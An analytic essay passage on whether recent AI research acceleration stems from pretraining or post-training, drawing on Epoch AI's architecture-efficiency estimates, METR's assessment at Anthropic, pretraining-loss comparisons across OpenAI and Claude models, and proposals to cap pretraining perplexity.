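Some of the most valuable inventions in pretraining help more as training runs get larger. Epoch AI describes a study that compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network for processing text. At 10^15 operations, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result, and at 3 × 10^16 it needed 26 times less.

Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that came from the switch to the Transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and amount of data. The other innovations in the study added little.

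Much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas may therefore have come from a few old ideas that became more useful as developers bought more hardware. With hardware fixed, that source of progress would end. Agents that had exhausted the gains from post-training could still invent a better architecture, but they might lack the compute for a training run large enough to show most of its benefit.

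The evidence for this is fairly weak. The study's experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on extrapolating a trend by another factor of 100,000. Epoch AI's author thinks the net effect on a software explosion is unclear, and points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data seems a more likely explanation, and agents could work on data with fixed hardware.

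Anthropic's recent models are another reason for doubt. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and some of them advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes RL. So better software can apparently improve models a lot without ever-larger training runs. But the strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations, and the Transformer's advantage should already be enormous at that scale.

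### What the acceleration at Anthropic shows

Frontier developers use more than post-training, so their progress is at most indirect evidence of how a loop limited to post-training would behave. It can still show whether AI is already speeding up research, and perhaps which stages of training are responsible.

The most detailed evidence on the first point is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They measured improvement with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that other reasonable ways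 of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Outsiders can't check its reasoning about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted it, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

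Doubling the pace of AI progress may require much more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats ability as the product of training compute and software efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2 to 3 times as fast for ability to grow twice as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10 because the faster pace has already used up some of the easier ideas. The figure is very rough. Near a ceiling, ideas would run out faster, so the same acceleration would require even more labour.

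None of this separates the gains from post-training from the gains from pretraining. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying it saw internal metrics on pretraining, RL and the compute used for each. But the published estimate comes from the scores of finished models, which combine the gains from both stages.

A rival explanation is that post-training caused most of the acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In a comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale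 RL for reasoning a year later. On this view, post-training is powerful, but it raised progress once to a faster steady rate, without a feedback loop.

METR leaves some room for this, since it says factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Its reasons for thinking AI now accounts for most of the speed-up are redacted, so readers can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's explanation.

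### Same loss, different abilities

Pretraining loss gives better evidence on the separate stages. It is the logarithm of perplexity and measures how poorly a base model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on RL. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference probably comes from something after pretraining.

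Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December 2026, two weeks after OpenAI released its own. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's examples, including these OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

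Ability rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a much better base model than either but gained only 10 points over GPT-4o. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of this pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

These comparisons are strong evidence that frontier developers have made large gains after pretraining. The 22 points are equal to more than a year and a half of progress at the reasoning era's rate of 14 points a year. But equal loss doesn't prove that two models share a base, since two different networks can predict text equally well. The o-series models also reason at length before they answer, so part of their lead comes from using more compute per question. And human researchers did most of this work, so the gains show that there was plenty of room for improvement above GPT-4o's level,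 but not how much a loop could improve a model or where K lies.

The gains in newer models are harder to attribute because pretraining loss and capability are improving at the same time. Anthropic's unreleased model of November 2026 has a much lower pretraining loss than earlier models and is much more capable than Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Neither METR's headline estimate nor Kaplan's comparisons show how much of the recent acceleration came from pretraining and how much from post-training.

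OpenAI hasn't limited itself to post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to the company's published figures, excluding its internal model, and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. A developer that kept its base model fixed while pretraining improved at that rate would miss out on large gains.

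### A cap that would close the exits

Developers might still agree to give up further pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. He proposes common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would promise not to cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A strict limit of this kind would leave post-training as one of the main ways to make models more capable, creating something close to the confined loop.

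Kaplan's examples suggest that the limit would leave much room for progress. o3 outscored GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss, so a cap that blocked GPT-4.5 would have allowed o3. According to oaoage, Kaplan also warns that a cap would push development towards RL, which might be more dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version of the cap worthwhile but worse than other ways of slowing development, partly because developers could game the measure. Loss is also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token.

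Even a well-enforced cap on loss would be looser than a fixed base model. A developer could keep pretraining smaller networks that predict text as well as the old one, and run more copies of them on the same chips. The number of AI researchers would then grow again, which a fixed base model mostly prevents.
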